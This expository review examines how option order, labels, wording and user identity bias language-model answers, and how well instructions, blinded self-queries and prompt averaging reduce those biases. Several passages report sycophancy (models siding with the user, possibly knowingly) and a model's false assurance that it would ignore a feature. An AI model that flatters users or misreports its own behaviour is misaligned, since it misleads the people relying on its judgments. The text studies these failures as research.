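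Telling the model about a feature seems to help when the model was using that feature as evidence, which may be why it worked for prices and not for order. The price statement tells the model which of two questions the researcher is asking, so the model can drop its guesses about competing products. A statement about order has no such ambiguity to resolve, because whether "apple" is closer to "pear" than to "brick" is the same question in either order. This explanation also fits the shopping agents that stopped following expert recommendations once the prompt mentioned that the user distrusted experts.

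### Instructions to be fair

Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 a fact about the order but not what to do with it. Zheng and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo an explicit instruction, telling it that the options had been shuffled and that it must consider them fairly and without bias. Their measure of selection bias, the spread in recall between the option letters, rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC. These increases are too small to show that the instruction made the bias worse, but it clearly didn't reduce it.

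Zheng and colleagues put their instruction in the system message, which comes before the question, and it worked no better than the sentence Brucks and Toubia put at the end of the prompt in Study 2. This result also answers a possible objection to Study 2, that the sentence came too late. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model had already processed the options without the sentence.

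*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and the results depended heavily on the task. When the models compared two answers from AI systems without such an instruction, their choice depended on the order in 30% to 66% of cases. Telling them that the order was random and irrelevant, and that position must not influence them, lowered a score for independence from position by 0.9 points. On judgment problems such as anchoring and sunk costs, an instruction to consider only objective facts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

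On opinion surveys, the same score improved by 40.5 points, but the experiment doesn't show how much the note about random order contributed. The prompt with the note also had shuffled options, while the comparison prompt kept the original order. If the models often preferred the first answer in the original surveys for its content, shuffling alone would have made them choose the first option less often.

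An instruction helped more clearly on questions about social stereotypes. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes and to answer "unknown" when unsure raised accuracy by 5.9 points. "Unknown" was the correct answer to the ambiguous questions, so the model only had to give an answer the instruction had pointed out, without working out how a stereotype was affecting it. Lee and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt meant to reduce omission bias. Two reduced it, including one that made the model state a moral principle before deciding, and two increased it. Even the two that reduced it partly replaced one inconsistent pattern of answers with another.

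Teachers who use a model to mark essays might want it to ignore the writing style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. In the grading prompt, they told two models not to penalize these changes. The table shows how many points out of ten the essays still lost.

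| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the models deducted almost nothing for style, perhaps because a correct solution is easy to recognize in any style, while an argument rewritten in slang may lose some precision. Jadhav and colleagues reasonably conclude that instructions fail to prevent the bias. But they never graded the essays without the instruction, so it may still have reduced the penalty.

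Newer models can also fail to ignore a feature when told to. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested whether models rate a task as less unpleasant after using a tool whose description suggests relief. The effect persisted when an added instruction told them to treat such language as cosmetic, and for a Gemini model it was numerically larger than without the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, so its result doesn't show whether it could have disregarded the wording.

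### Told to ignore race and gender

Most of these experiments measure whether a bias got smaller. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses a more demanding test, whether a model told to ignore a piece of information gives the answer it would have given without it. Researchers can check this with a model, though not with a person, by deleting the information and running the prompt again.

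The experiment used 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, in which "yes" always favoured the person. Each scenario had eight versions, which described the person as male or female and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, making 520 prompts. A further, redacted version of each scenario left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

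Counting yeses and noes would miss most of the changes, so they measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes". The scores *z* from which a model computes its token probabilities are called logits. At temperature 1, the formula in the first section gives

*z*(yes) − *z*(no) = ln [ *P*(yes) / *P*(no) ]

A difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. A difference of one logit corresponds to a 73% chance of "yes" against "no", and 3.85 logits to 98%.

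The table shows how far, on average, each model's answer was from its answer to the redacted scenario.

| Instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when the information was redacted. The most literal request, to answer as if the information were unknown, did worst in both models.

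Yet the same instructions partly reduced the differences between groups overall, although both models still favoured Black applicants under all three, and Qwen's preference for women persisted and grew slightly under two of them. The gaps can shrink even as the answers move further from the redacted ones. Suppose a model's lean towards "yes" is 1 logit in the redacted scenario, and 2 for a woman and 0 for a man when the prompt gives gender. The gap between them is 2 and the average distance from the redacted answer is 1. If the instruction moves the woman to 5.5 and the man to 4.5, the gap halves while the average distance rises to 4. The model then treats the two more equally, but it leans further towards "yes" for both than it does when gender is redacted.

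Something like this happened with Qwen, which leaned further towards "yes" under all three instructions than it did in the redacted scenarios. That would look like an improvement to someone who only checks for equal treatment, but not to a bank that wanted to keep its usual lending standard.

In some scenarios the bias reversed. GPT-4.1 favoured men for one scholarship by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender.

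A large move in logits can barely change the probability of an answer. Going from 6 logits to 10 only raises the chance of "yes" from 99.8% to 99.995%, so an average distance of 9.24 doesn't mean that most decisions changed. The redacted scenarios also lacked the extra instruction, so part of the distance may be a general effect of adding those words to any prompt. Adding them to the redacted scenarios as well would have measured that effect.

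### Asking a copy that never had the information

Christian and Mazor next gave the models the full scenario, then a redacted version in the same conversation, and told them to imagine they had never seen the original. Differences between groups were no longer statistically detectable. But the answers were 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1 from those the models gave when they saw only the redacted version, which was further than with no intervention. The race and gender were still in the text the models used to compute their answers.

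Letting each model consult a fresh copy of itself worked better. The researchers gave the model a tool that sends a prompt to the copy, which can't see the conversation. When the copy answered a properly redacted scenario, the original model usually adopted that answer. Its answers were then closer to those for redacted scenarios than under any other method, and no significant differences between groups remained.

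The models did this less well unaided. GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30% when told to ignore race and gender, but both almost never used it when told not to discriminate. In the calls they made after being told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third and Qwen in 78%. For now, the method is reliable only when a person or a separate program does the redacting.

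In a second experiment, Christian and Mazor applied the same idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. They wrote 60 disputes with a full account from each party, and changed only which account the prompt labelled as the user's and which came first. Labelling a position as the user's moved GPT-4.1 towards it by 9.34 logits on average and Qwen by 16.10. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a bias of 2.5 to 6.6 logits towards the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits against the user. Qwen's bias towards the user stayed above 11 logits under every instruction.

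This time the copy saw the parties under random letters instead of "me" and "them". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some sycophancy remained. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, which may be too strong. The model that gave the final answer still had the user's identity in its prompt, so the original bias could have affected how it weighed the copy's verdict without it knowingly favouring the user. A user who wants the unbiased verdict can take the copy's answer directly.

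### Why the instruction fails

Adding "ignore the position" to a prompt doesn't remove the position from the model's input, so the model still computes its answer from each option's content, letter and position together. At best, the instruction can make the model compensate for the position's effect.

To compensate correctly, the model would have to know how large its bias is. Take the first section's lead on content, *d*, and bias, *b*. If the instruction leads the model to subtract *c*, the answer depends on

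*d* + *b* − *c*

and the bias disappears only if *c* equals *b*. But the model computes its preference as a whole, and nothing in the process separates *b* from *d*. Measuring *b* takes a second run with the feature removed or changed. GPT-4.1's response to the instruction against sycophancy shows what can happen without one. The bias was 9.34 logits and the instruction moved the answers by 9.34 + 5.94 = 15.28, so the correction was over 60% too large. The milder instructions moved them by only about 3 to 7 logits, which was too little.

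Christian and Mazor argue that better models won't solve this, because a larger model that simulates itself has more to simulate. The argument seems too strong, since a rough estimate of *b* would often be enough, and a model with a small bias needs little correction. They also cite research in which models trained to predict their own behaviour could do so to some extent, but an ordinary instruction provides no such training.

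The instruction is also a new feature of the prompt and has its own effects. This is the best explanation for Llama 3.1's shift to the second item under two contradictory statements. It could also explain some of the movement towards "yes" in the hiring and lending scenarios, if a warning about discrimination makes a refusal seem less acceptable whoever the applicant is. Gui and Toubia saw something similar when they tried to fix their price experiment by stating the price of a competing product. In their Coca-Cola example, this made the competitor's price too important. The simulated shoppers bought the product if it cost no more than its competitor and refused it otherwise, a rule that real shoppers don't follow so strictly.

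Even an instruction about output format can increase a bias. In *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, Eicher and Irgolič (2024) asked gpt-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's claude-instant-1.2 to pick any three items from a list. They counted how often a model returned the first three in order, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time with five items and less often with longer lists. Both models did this more often when they had to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format. When gpt-3.5-turbo picked the items in one call and formatted them in a second, its rate fell by between 37% and 81%.

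Eicher and Irgolič compare this to a person taking shortcuts when a task demands too much attention. A simpler explanation may be that the combined prompt was longer and repeated the whole list as part of the format. In either case, splitting a task can reduce an order bias. Eicher and Irgolič suspect, from preliminary work, that telling a model to choose without bias would only produce a different uneven pattern.

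A less likely explanation is that models overlook these instructions. In the *CogBias* experiments, a simple classifier that read the internal states of Llama and Qwen could tell with over 99% accuracy whether a prompt contained a debiasing instruction, yet the instruction hardly changed the order bias in paired comparisons. The classifier's accuracy shows only that the words of the instruction left a clear trace, and it succeeded even in early layers, where the model has done little with the meaning of those words.

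A model's statement that it will ignore a feature is therefore very weak evidence that it will, as GPT-4's false assurance to Brucks and Toubia showed. The model had no record of how its answers changed when the options were reordered, so an admission of bias would have been no better as evidence. Swapping the options and asking again tests the claim directly and takes only one more call.

### People told to disregard something

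People also struggle to ignore information when told to. In hindsight bias, people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. Christian and Mazor cite experiments in which this bias persisted when researchers told participants to overcome it, and others in which people could not fully pretend ignorance even when they had an incentive. Huang and colleagues cite reviews in which anchors continued to affect people's estimates after a warning. Similarly, experiments with mock juries have often found that testimony still affects verdicts after jurors are told to disregard it.

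A model told to ignore a feature has to guess how large a correction to make, as people do. A juror who tries hard to disregard damaging testimony might end up too lenient, and a court can't retry the case before the same juror as if the testimony had never been heard. A model can't forget a feature on request either, but it starts each new call with no memory of the last one unless the software supplies it, so it's easy to remove the feature from the prompt and ask again.

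### Gender can be deleted, but order can't

A separate call with the applicant's gender deleted works because a loan application is still complete without it. Someone can then treat the answer as the model's judgment without that information. But the deletion can be incomplete, since a pronoun or the name of a women's college may still reveal the applicant's gender. Deleting a feature can also remove relevant information, such as a patient's sex in a medical question where it affects the diagnosis.

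A prompt that contains two options has to list them in some order, so no copy of the model can compare them without seeing them in some order. Reversing the list only replaces one order with another. Showing each option in a separate prompt removes the order but also the direct comparison, and this made every model less accurate in Ebadian and colleagues' test of research designs. Labels are easier to delete, but deleting them can strengthen the order bias, as described in the section on labels. A question also has to be worded in some way, so there is no unframed version to send to the copy.

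Researchers can't obtain the answer a model would have given without one of these features, so they can't use it as a standard. Christian and Mazor had this problem in their experiment on disputes. They could hide which party was the user, but one account still had to come first, so they presented every dispute in both orders and averaged the results.

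## Whether any prompt can be neutral

A user who can't delete the order or wording of a question might look for an order and a wording that do no harm. Brucks and Toubia argue that there is no such thing as a neutral prompt, so trying to engineer the one best prompt "may be a futile exercise". Their argument has three premises:

1. Every prompt that offers a choice has some order, some labels and some wording.
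2. Each of these features can change the answer.
3. Nobody can list all of these effects in advance.

They conclude that no single prompt is neutral.

This conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that nobody can tell that a prompt is neutral just by reading it. The second premise is that a feature can change an answer, but it may not change this one. The third is about what people know, and a prompt could be free of bias without anyone being able to tell. In practice, not being able to tell is nearly as bad as having no neutral prompts, because a user who can't recognize a neutral prompt can't choose one.

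### The cafeteria

The argument comes from work on choice architecture. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) wrote in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that defaults, framing and starting points inevitably influence people's choices, so some paternalism is unavoidable. In a later book they illustrated this with Carolyn, who runs school cafeterias and knows that students tend to take the food they notice most. She could arrange the food to improve the students' diets, to match what the students think is best for themselves, to raise profits, or at random. Each arrangement would affect what they eat.

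Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, point out that this example doesn't make paternalism inevitable, since Carolyn could arrange the food for profit or at random. It doesn't make nudging inevitable either, because a nudge has to be easy to resist and she could instead put the desserts somewhere inconvenient. Any layout will have some influence, but they call this trivially true, and critics of nudging accept it.

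Those critics, including Hausman, Welch and Grüne-Yanoff, object that accidental influence is morally different from deliberate influence, so a government can still refrain from steering people. Ivanković and Moles reply that the difference shrinks as knowledge grows. If Carolyn can predict the effect of every layout, including the one she would leave untouched, she controls the outcome whichever she picks. A novice who knows the effect of only one layout can avoid it, so customers can fairly complain if he uses it.

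Gregory Mitchell also objected that people can overcome these influences. For example, asking them to give reasons can reduce framing effects. Ivanković and Moles answer that nobody can reflect on every choice. For a few days, a student might read posters about how the cafeteria influences him, then get busy with exams and stop noticing them.

The moral objection matters little for measurement, because an accidental order distorts an answer as much as a deliberate one. But it does matter for responsibility, because someone who knows that a model tends to choose the first option, and still lists a preferred candidate first, can't call the result an accident. Mitchell's objection applies to models better than the reply to it does, since a model doesn't get busy with exams and could reason before every answer. But reasoning removes only some of a model's biases, as the section on justification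 showed.

A researcher has an advantage over a cafeteria, which can serve each lunch in only one layout. The researcher can ask a model the same question in many layouts, and no call carries over information from the others. The argument against neutrality applies to single prompts, and Brucks and Toubia recommend combining many prompts.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "neutral" means.

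| Meaning | Can a single prompt be neutral in this sense? |
|---|---|
| It has no arbitrary features | No, if it offers a choice |
| Its features don't affect this answer | Yes, but only other prompts can reveal it |
| Its features cancel out | No, because only a set of prompts can be balanced |
| The model can't respond to its features | Yes, for the features that the model's design excludes |

If a neutral prompt is one without arbitrary features, it is easy to show that no prompt can be neutral. But this tells us little, because an arbitrary order may make no difference to the answer.

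If a neutral prompt is one whose features don't affect the answer, many prompts qualify. When a model clearly favours one side of a moral dilemma, for example, rewording the question barely changes its answer. Finding out which answers are this stable is difficult. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution: a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then rearranged the options and reversed the question, asking what was *not* the main contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the classifications changed, with fewer changes in the larger models.

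So at least three-quarters of the answers stayed the same after each change. But in the rarer categories, about half of the classifications that matched the experts' were unreliable by Li's tests. A correct answer can therefore still depend on the layout. A stable answer has also passed only the tests that someone tried, and by the third premise there are always others.

### Models that can't respond to option order

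A model can also be neutral by design. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) modifies ordinary language models so that the order of the options can't affect the answer. It changes the position encoding and one-directional attention, which normally give a model information about order.

First, it gives every option the same starting position. In one example, the question takes up positions 0 to 5, each option starts at position 6, and any text after the options continues from position 12. The positions still encode the order of the words within each option, but they don't place any option before another.

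Second, it lets the tokens of the prompt draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, except that a token in one option can't draw directly on a token in another. If *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 when token *i* can draw on token *j*, then for tokens in the prompt

*M*ᵢⱼ = 0 if *i* and *j* belong to different options in the same list, and 1 otherwise.

Without this restriction, the model would confuse some prompts that mean different things. Suppose one item in the list says that a person thinks Paris is great, and another says that the same person thinks London is awful. Swapping "great" and "awful" reverses the person's opinions but leaves the same words at the same positions. The restriction ties each adjective to its own city.

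The proof that order has no effect relies on every token keeping its position number and its access to the same tokens when the options move. Each layer therefore computes the same values, stored in a different order. The token that produces the answer takes a weighted sum of these values, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. On a real computer, rounding can make the sum depend very slightly on order, so Egressy and Stühmer ran their models at higher numerical precision.

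They applied the method to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each one separately on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured average accuracy over different option orders, and also a stricter accuracy that counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order they tried. The modified models matched or beat the ordinary ones on the average and clearly beat them on the stricter measure. The second premise is therefore false for option order in these models.

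This neutrality is narrow. Egressy and Stühmer had to remove the option numbers from one set of questions because the numbers reintroduce an order. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which uses shared positions in models that process images, also drops the option letters in its main experiments. Neither method addresses framing, and both require changing the model, which users of a commercial service can't do.

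*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a transformer made only of one-directional attention layers can't learn to undo a shuffle, even when the input describes the shuffle. Ordinary models have other components too, so the proof doesn't rule out that they could learn to put the options into a standard order internally.

Software can make a model's answers independent of the order in which the user lists the options, without any training, by sorting the options alphabetically before sending them to the model. Apart from variation between runs, the answer would then be the same whatever order the user chose. But if the model favours the first option, the system will now favour Adams over Young every time, so it can still be unfair. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a system whose answers never depend on order can't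 have an overall preference for a position. That is true here of positions in the user's list, but only because sorting has turned the model's preference for a position into a preference for names early in the alphabet.

Another way to remove the effect of order is to score each option without showing the model the others. Li proposes a separate prompt for each category, and *Prism-1* (2026) aims for scores for Jev-style models that don't depend on an option's position or on the other options. But the model can then no longer compare options directly, and losing that comparison lowered accuracy on Ebadian and colleagues' research designs.

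### A vote over 32 prompts

Brucks and Toubia tested balance on the data from their first study. For each triplet of sets, they took the model's majority answer across 32 prompts on whether Set 2 or Set 3 was closer to Set 1. They had drawn the sets at random, so an unbiased chooser should have no general preference for Set 2, but the most biased individual prompts produced Set 2 every time. Over all 32 prompts, GPT-4 chose Set 2 50.01% of the time and Llama 3.1 chose it 50.06%. The least biased individual prompts were different for the two models.

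The two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They are apparently shares of all the individual answers, since 50.01% matches 2,724 of GPT-4's 5,447 usable answers. They can't be shares of 180 majority verdicts, because those shares would move in steps of 0.56 points and couldn't equal 50.01%. A balanced design pushes the share of individual answers towards 50% however the model chooses.

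A model that ignores the sets and always picks the first option shows the problem:

| Listed first | Question | Model's answer | Vote for the closer set | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2 | Which is closer? | Set 2 | Set 2 | 8 |
| Set 2 | Which is farther? | Set 2 | Set 3 | 8 |
| Set 3 | Which is closer? | Set 3 | Set 3 | 8 |
| Set 3 | Which is farther? | Set 3 | Set 2 | 8 |

The vote is 16 to 16 for every triplet, so it is balanced but contains no information about which set is closer. Brucks and Toubia make the same point about a coin toss, which is unbiased but inaccurate.

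Brucks and Toubia therefore also checked accuracy. They repeated the first study with single words instead of sets and compared GPT-4's answers with Word2Vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar lists usually have related meanings. Combining the prompts made GPT-4's answers less biased and, by this standard, more accurate. So GPT-4's votes, unlike those of the model in the table, contained real information about the words. But the researchers call Word2Vec a noisy proxy, and the check doesn't show that voting would improve harder judgments, such as which job applicant is better.

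A vote can also throw away a weak preference that the model does have. Suppose a model prefers option X by 0.2 logits, and being listed first is worth 1 logit. At temperature 0, it picks whichever option comes first, so two prompts in opposite orders produce a tie. At temperature 1, using the logistic function *σ* from the section on framing, it picks X with probability

*σ*(0.2 + 1) = 0.77 when X is first, and *σ*(0.2 − 1) = 0.31 when X is second.

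The average is 0.54, so over many calls the model would choose X slightly more than half the time. When the position effect is large, averaging probabilities or repeated samples therefore preserves more information than counting one answer per prompt. PriDe also works with probabilities.

The margin of the vote is also useful. A result of 30 to 2 means that the layout hardly mattered, while 17 to 15 means that the model had little basis for choosing or that the layout outweighed it. A person should probably review any question with a result that close.

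The main drawback is the number of model calls. Voting over every possible order takes *k*! calls for *k* options, or 120 for five. Egressy and Stühmer tried only 24 of the 120 orders on their five-option questions. Brucks and Toubia suggest that software could create and combine the prompts automatically, and that users who find a full design too demanding should at least balance order and labels. For a feature the user can delete, such as an applicant's gender, asking a blinded copy of the model is simpler.

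Asking for several answers within one prompt would be cheaper than varying the prompt, but it is a poor substitute. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight, and averaged them. This did not reliably reduce errors or biases. In one experiment, asking for the weights widened the gap between two framings by 3.88 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. All five estimates come from the same prompt, with the same order and wording, and the model can see the earlier ones when it writes the later ones, so averaging can't cancel an influence they share.

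### Which prompts to average over

Balance is easiest to define for order. Three options have six possible orders, and a researcher can use them all. The same goes for assigning the letters A, B and C to three options. But no rule determines whether the labels should also include numbers, Greek letters or symbols, and there is no complete list of ways to word a question.

Averaging a model's answers over a set of prompts still involves an arbitrary decision, because the result depends on which prompts the researcher includes. If a model answers yes 80% of the time to one wording and 40% to another, the average is 60% when the set contains equal numbers of each and 72% when four-fifths of the prompts use the first wording.

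Huang reversed moral questions in two ways, by exchanging "approve" and "oppose" or by rewriting the whole question. GPT-5.6-Luna's average stance over the balanced yes/no prompts was similar with both methods, at −0.16 and −0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1. Its verdict attachment, which balancing word and position can't remove, changed much more. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, rewriting the question moved the average closer to zero, because both models then said "no" to nearly everything. An average near zero can therefore mean either that a model is undecided or that it hardly responded to the content of the question.

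Personality tests by Schwager and colleagues show how much these choices can affect a model's answers. The researchers measured the difference between two sets of answer probabilities as the smallest shift that would turn one into the other. Moving all the probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as one step. On a five-point questionnaire, two prompts meant to be equivalent produced answers that differed by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on average, depending on the model.

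They then compared the influence of the prompt with that of the character the model was playing. If *a* is the share of the variation explained by the four supposedly irrelevant features together, and *c* is the share explained by the character, the artifact share is

*a* / (*a* + *c*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, the artifact share is 60%. This share exceeded 50% for many questions, including some questions put to the largest models.

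Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging over all 625 versions of a prompt to estimate how a character would really answer, but they haven't compared such averages with people's answers. They acknowledge that the measured variation depends on which versions they included. They took most of the versions from published research, so the average would reflect the prompts researchers tend to write. That suits someone checking whether published results are robust, but not necessarily someone who wants to know how a model will respond to the public. They also never reversed the answer scale, so averaging could leave an order bias in place.

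Even perfect balance removes only the biases caused by the features that were balanced. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Jev and eight similar models on tasks such as rating how toxic a comment is. The models used too few of the available rating levels. On one 14-level toxicity scale, Jev put 66.2% of the comments at a single level, although the comments were spread roughly evenly across all 14.

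To measure this, Gao and colleagues calculated the effective number of levels in use:

*N* = exp(−Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ)

where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers at level *j*. Someone who uses five levels equally has an *N* of 5, and someone who divides all the answers equally between two levels has an *N* of 2. If the correct answers have an *N* of 5 and the model's have an *N* of 2, the model's figure is 60% too low, which counts as a bias of 60 points.

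On six rating tasks, the average bias ranged from 35.0 to 52.5 points across the nine models with the levels in their original order. Randomizing the order reduced the bias in every model, but only to between 26.1 and 46.0 points. Position therefore caused part of the bias, but a large part had some other cause. More prompts of the same kind would only have measured the remaining bias more precisely. Shuffling a rating scale also produces some odd prompts, since people rarely list "good" between "terrible" and "poor", so the reduction may not come from balancing position alone.

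Training worked better on the tasks it covered. Gao and colleagues trained two of the open models on 32,000 examples from eight rating tasks, and both then used the scales in those tasks much more fully. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, also improved on other rating tasks, but the smaller one did so less consistently.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

A researcher can leave out labels and answer words instead of balancing them. In a further experiment, Huang described each moral dilemma and its two possible courses of action, then asked the model to write what it would do. The prompt offered no lettered options, rating scale or yes/no choice. A second model, the judge, read the reply and recorded which course the first model chose, or that it did not clearly commit to either.

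Models could have avoided the question but rarely did. Huang collected 23,035 replies, and two judge models from different families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. They never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 cases where both found one, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision.

The judge is also a language model with a prompt, so it could have order and label biases too. Huang swapped the order of the judge's options in 2,257 cases and replaced its labels with neutral ones in 1,123, and neither change reversed any decision. Huang also checked 120 of the hardest replies by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. The human reading nearly always agreed with the judges on which course a reply chose. On whether the reply made a clear choice at all, it agreed with one judge in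 only 88% of cases and with the other in 78%. Clear replies are easy to classify, but vague ones should probably stay recorded as vague.

The 99.3% figure shows that the judges read the decisions consistently, but this doesn't mean the decisions were unbiased. Two judges can agree perfectly about a choice that the model made only because of how the prompt described the dilemma. Comparing the written decisions with other measures of the same dilemmas gives better evidence. Their typical correlation was 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings and equally high with the balanced yes/no answers, so three methods with different weaknesses ranked the dilemmas in much the same way. But a correlation can't detect a bias that shifts every decision by the same amount, such as a general lean towards whichever course the prompt describes last.

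Asking for a free-text answer removes the answer word and the label, but the prompt still has to describe one course of action before the other. A careful user would therefore ask for the decision twice, with the courses in opposite orders, and have a judge transcribe both replies. This takes four calls instead of 32 but leaves any effect of the scenario's wording in place.
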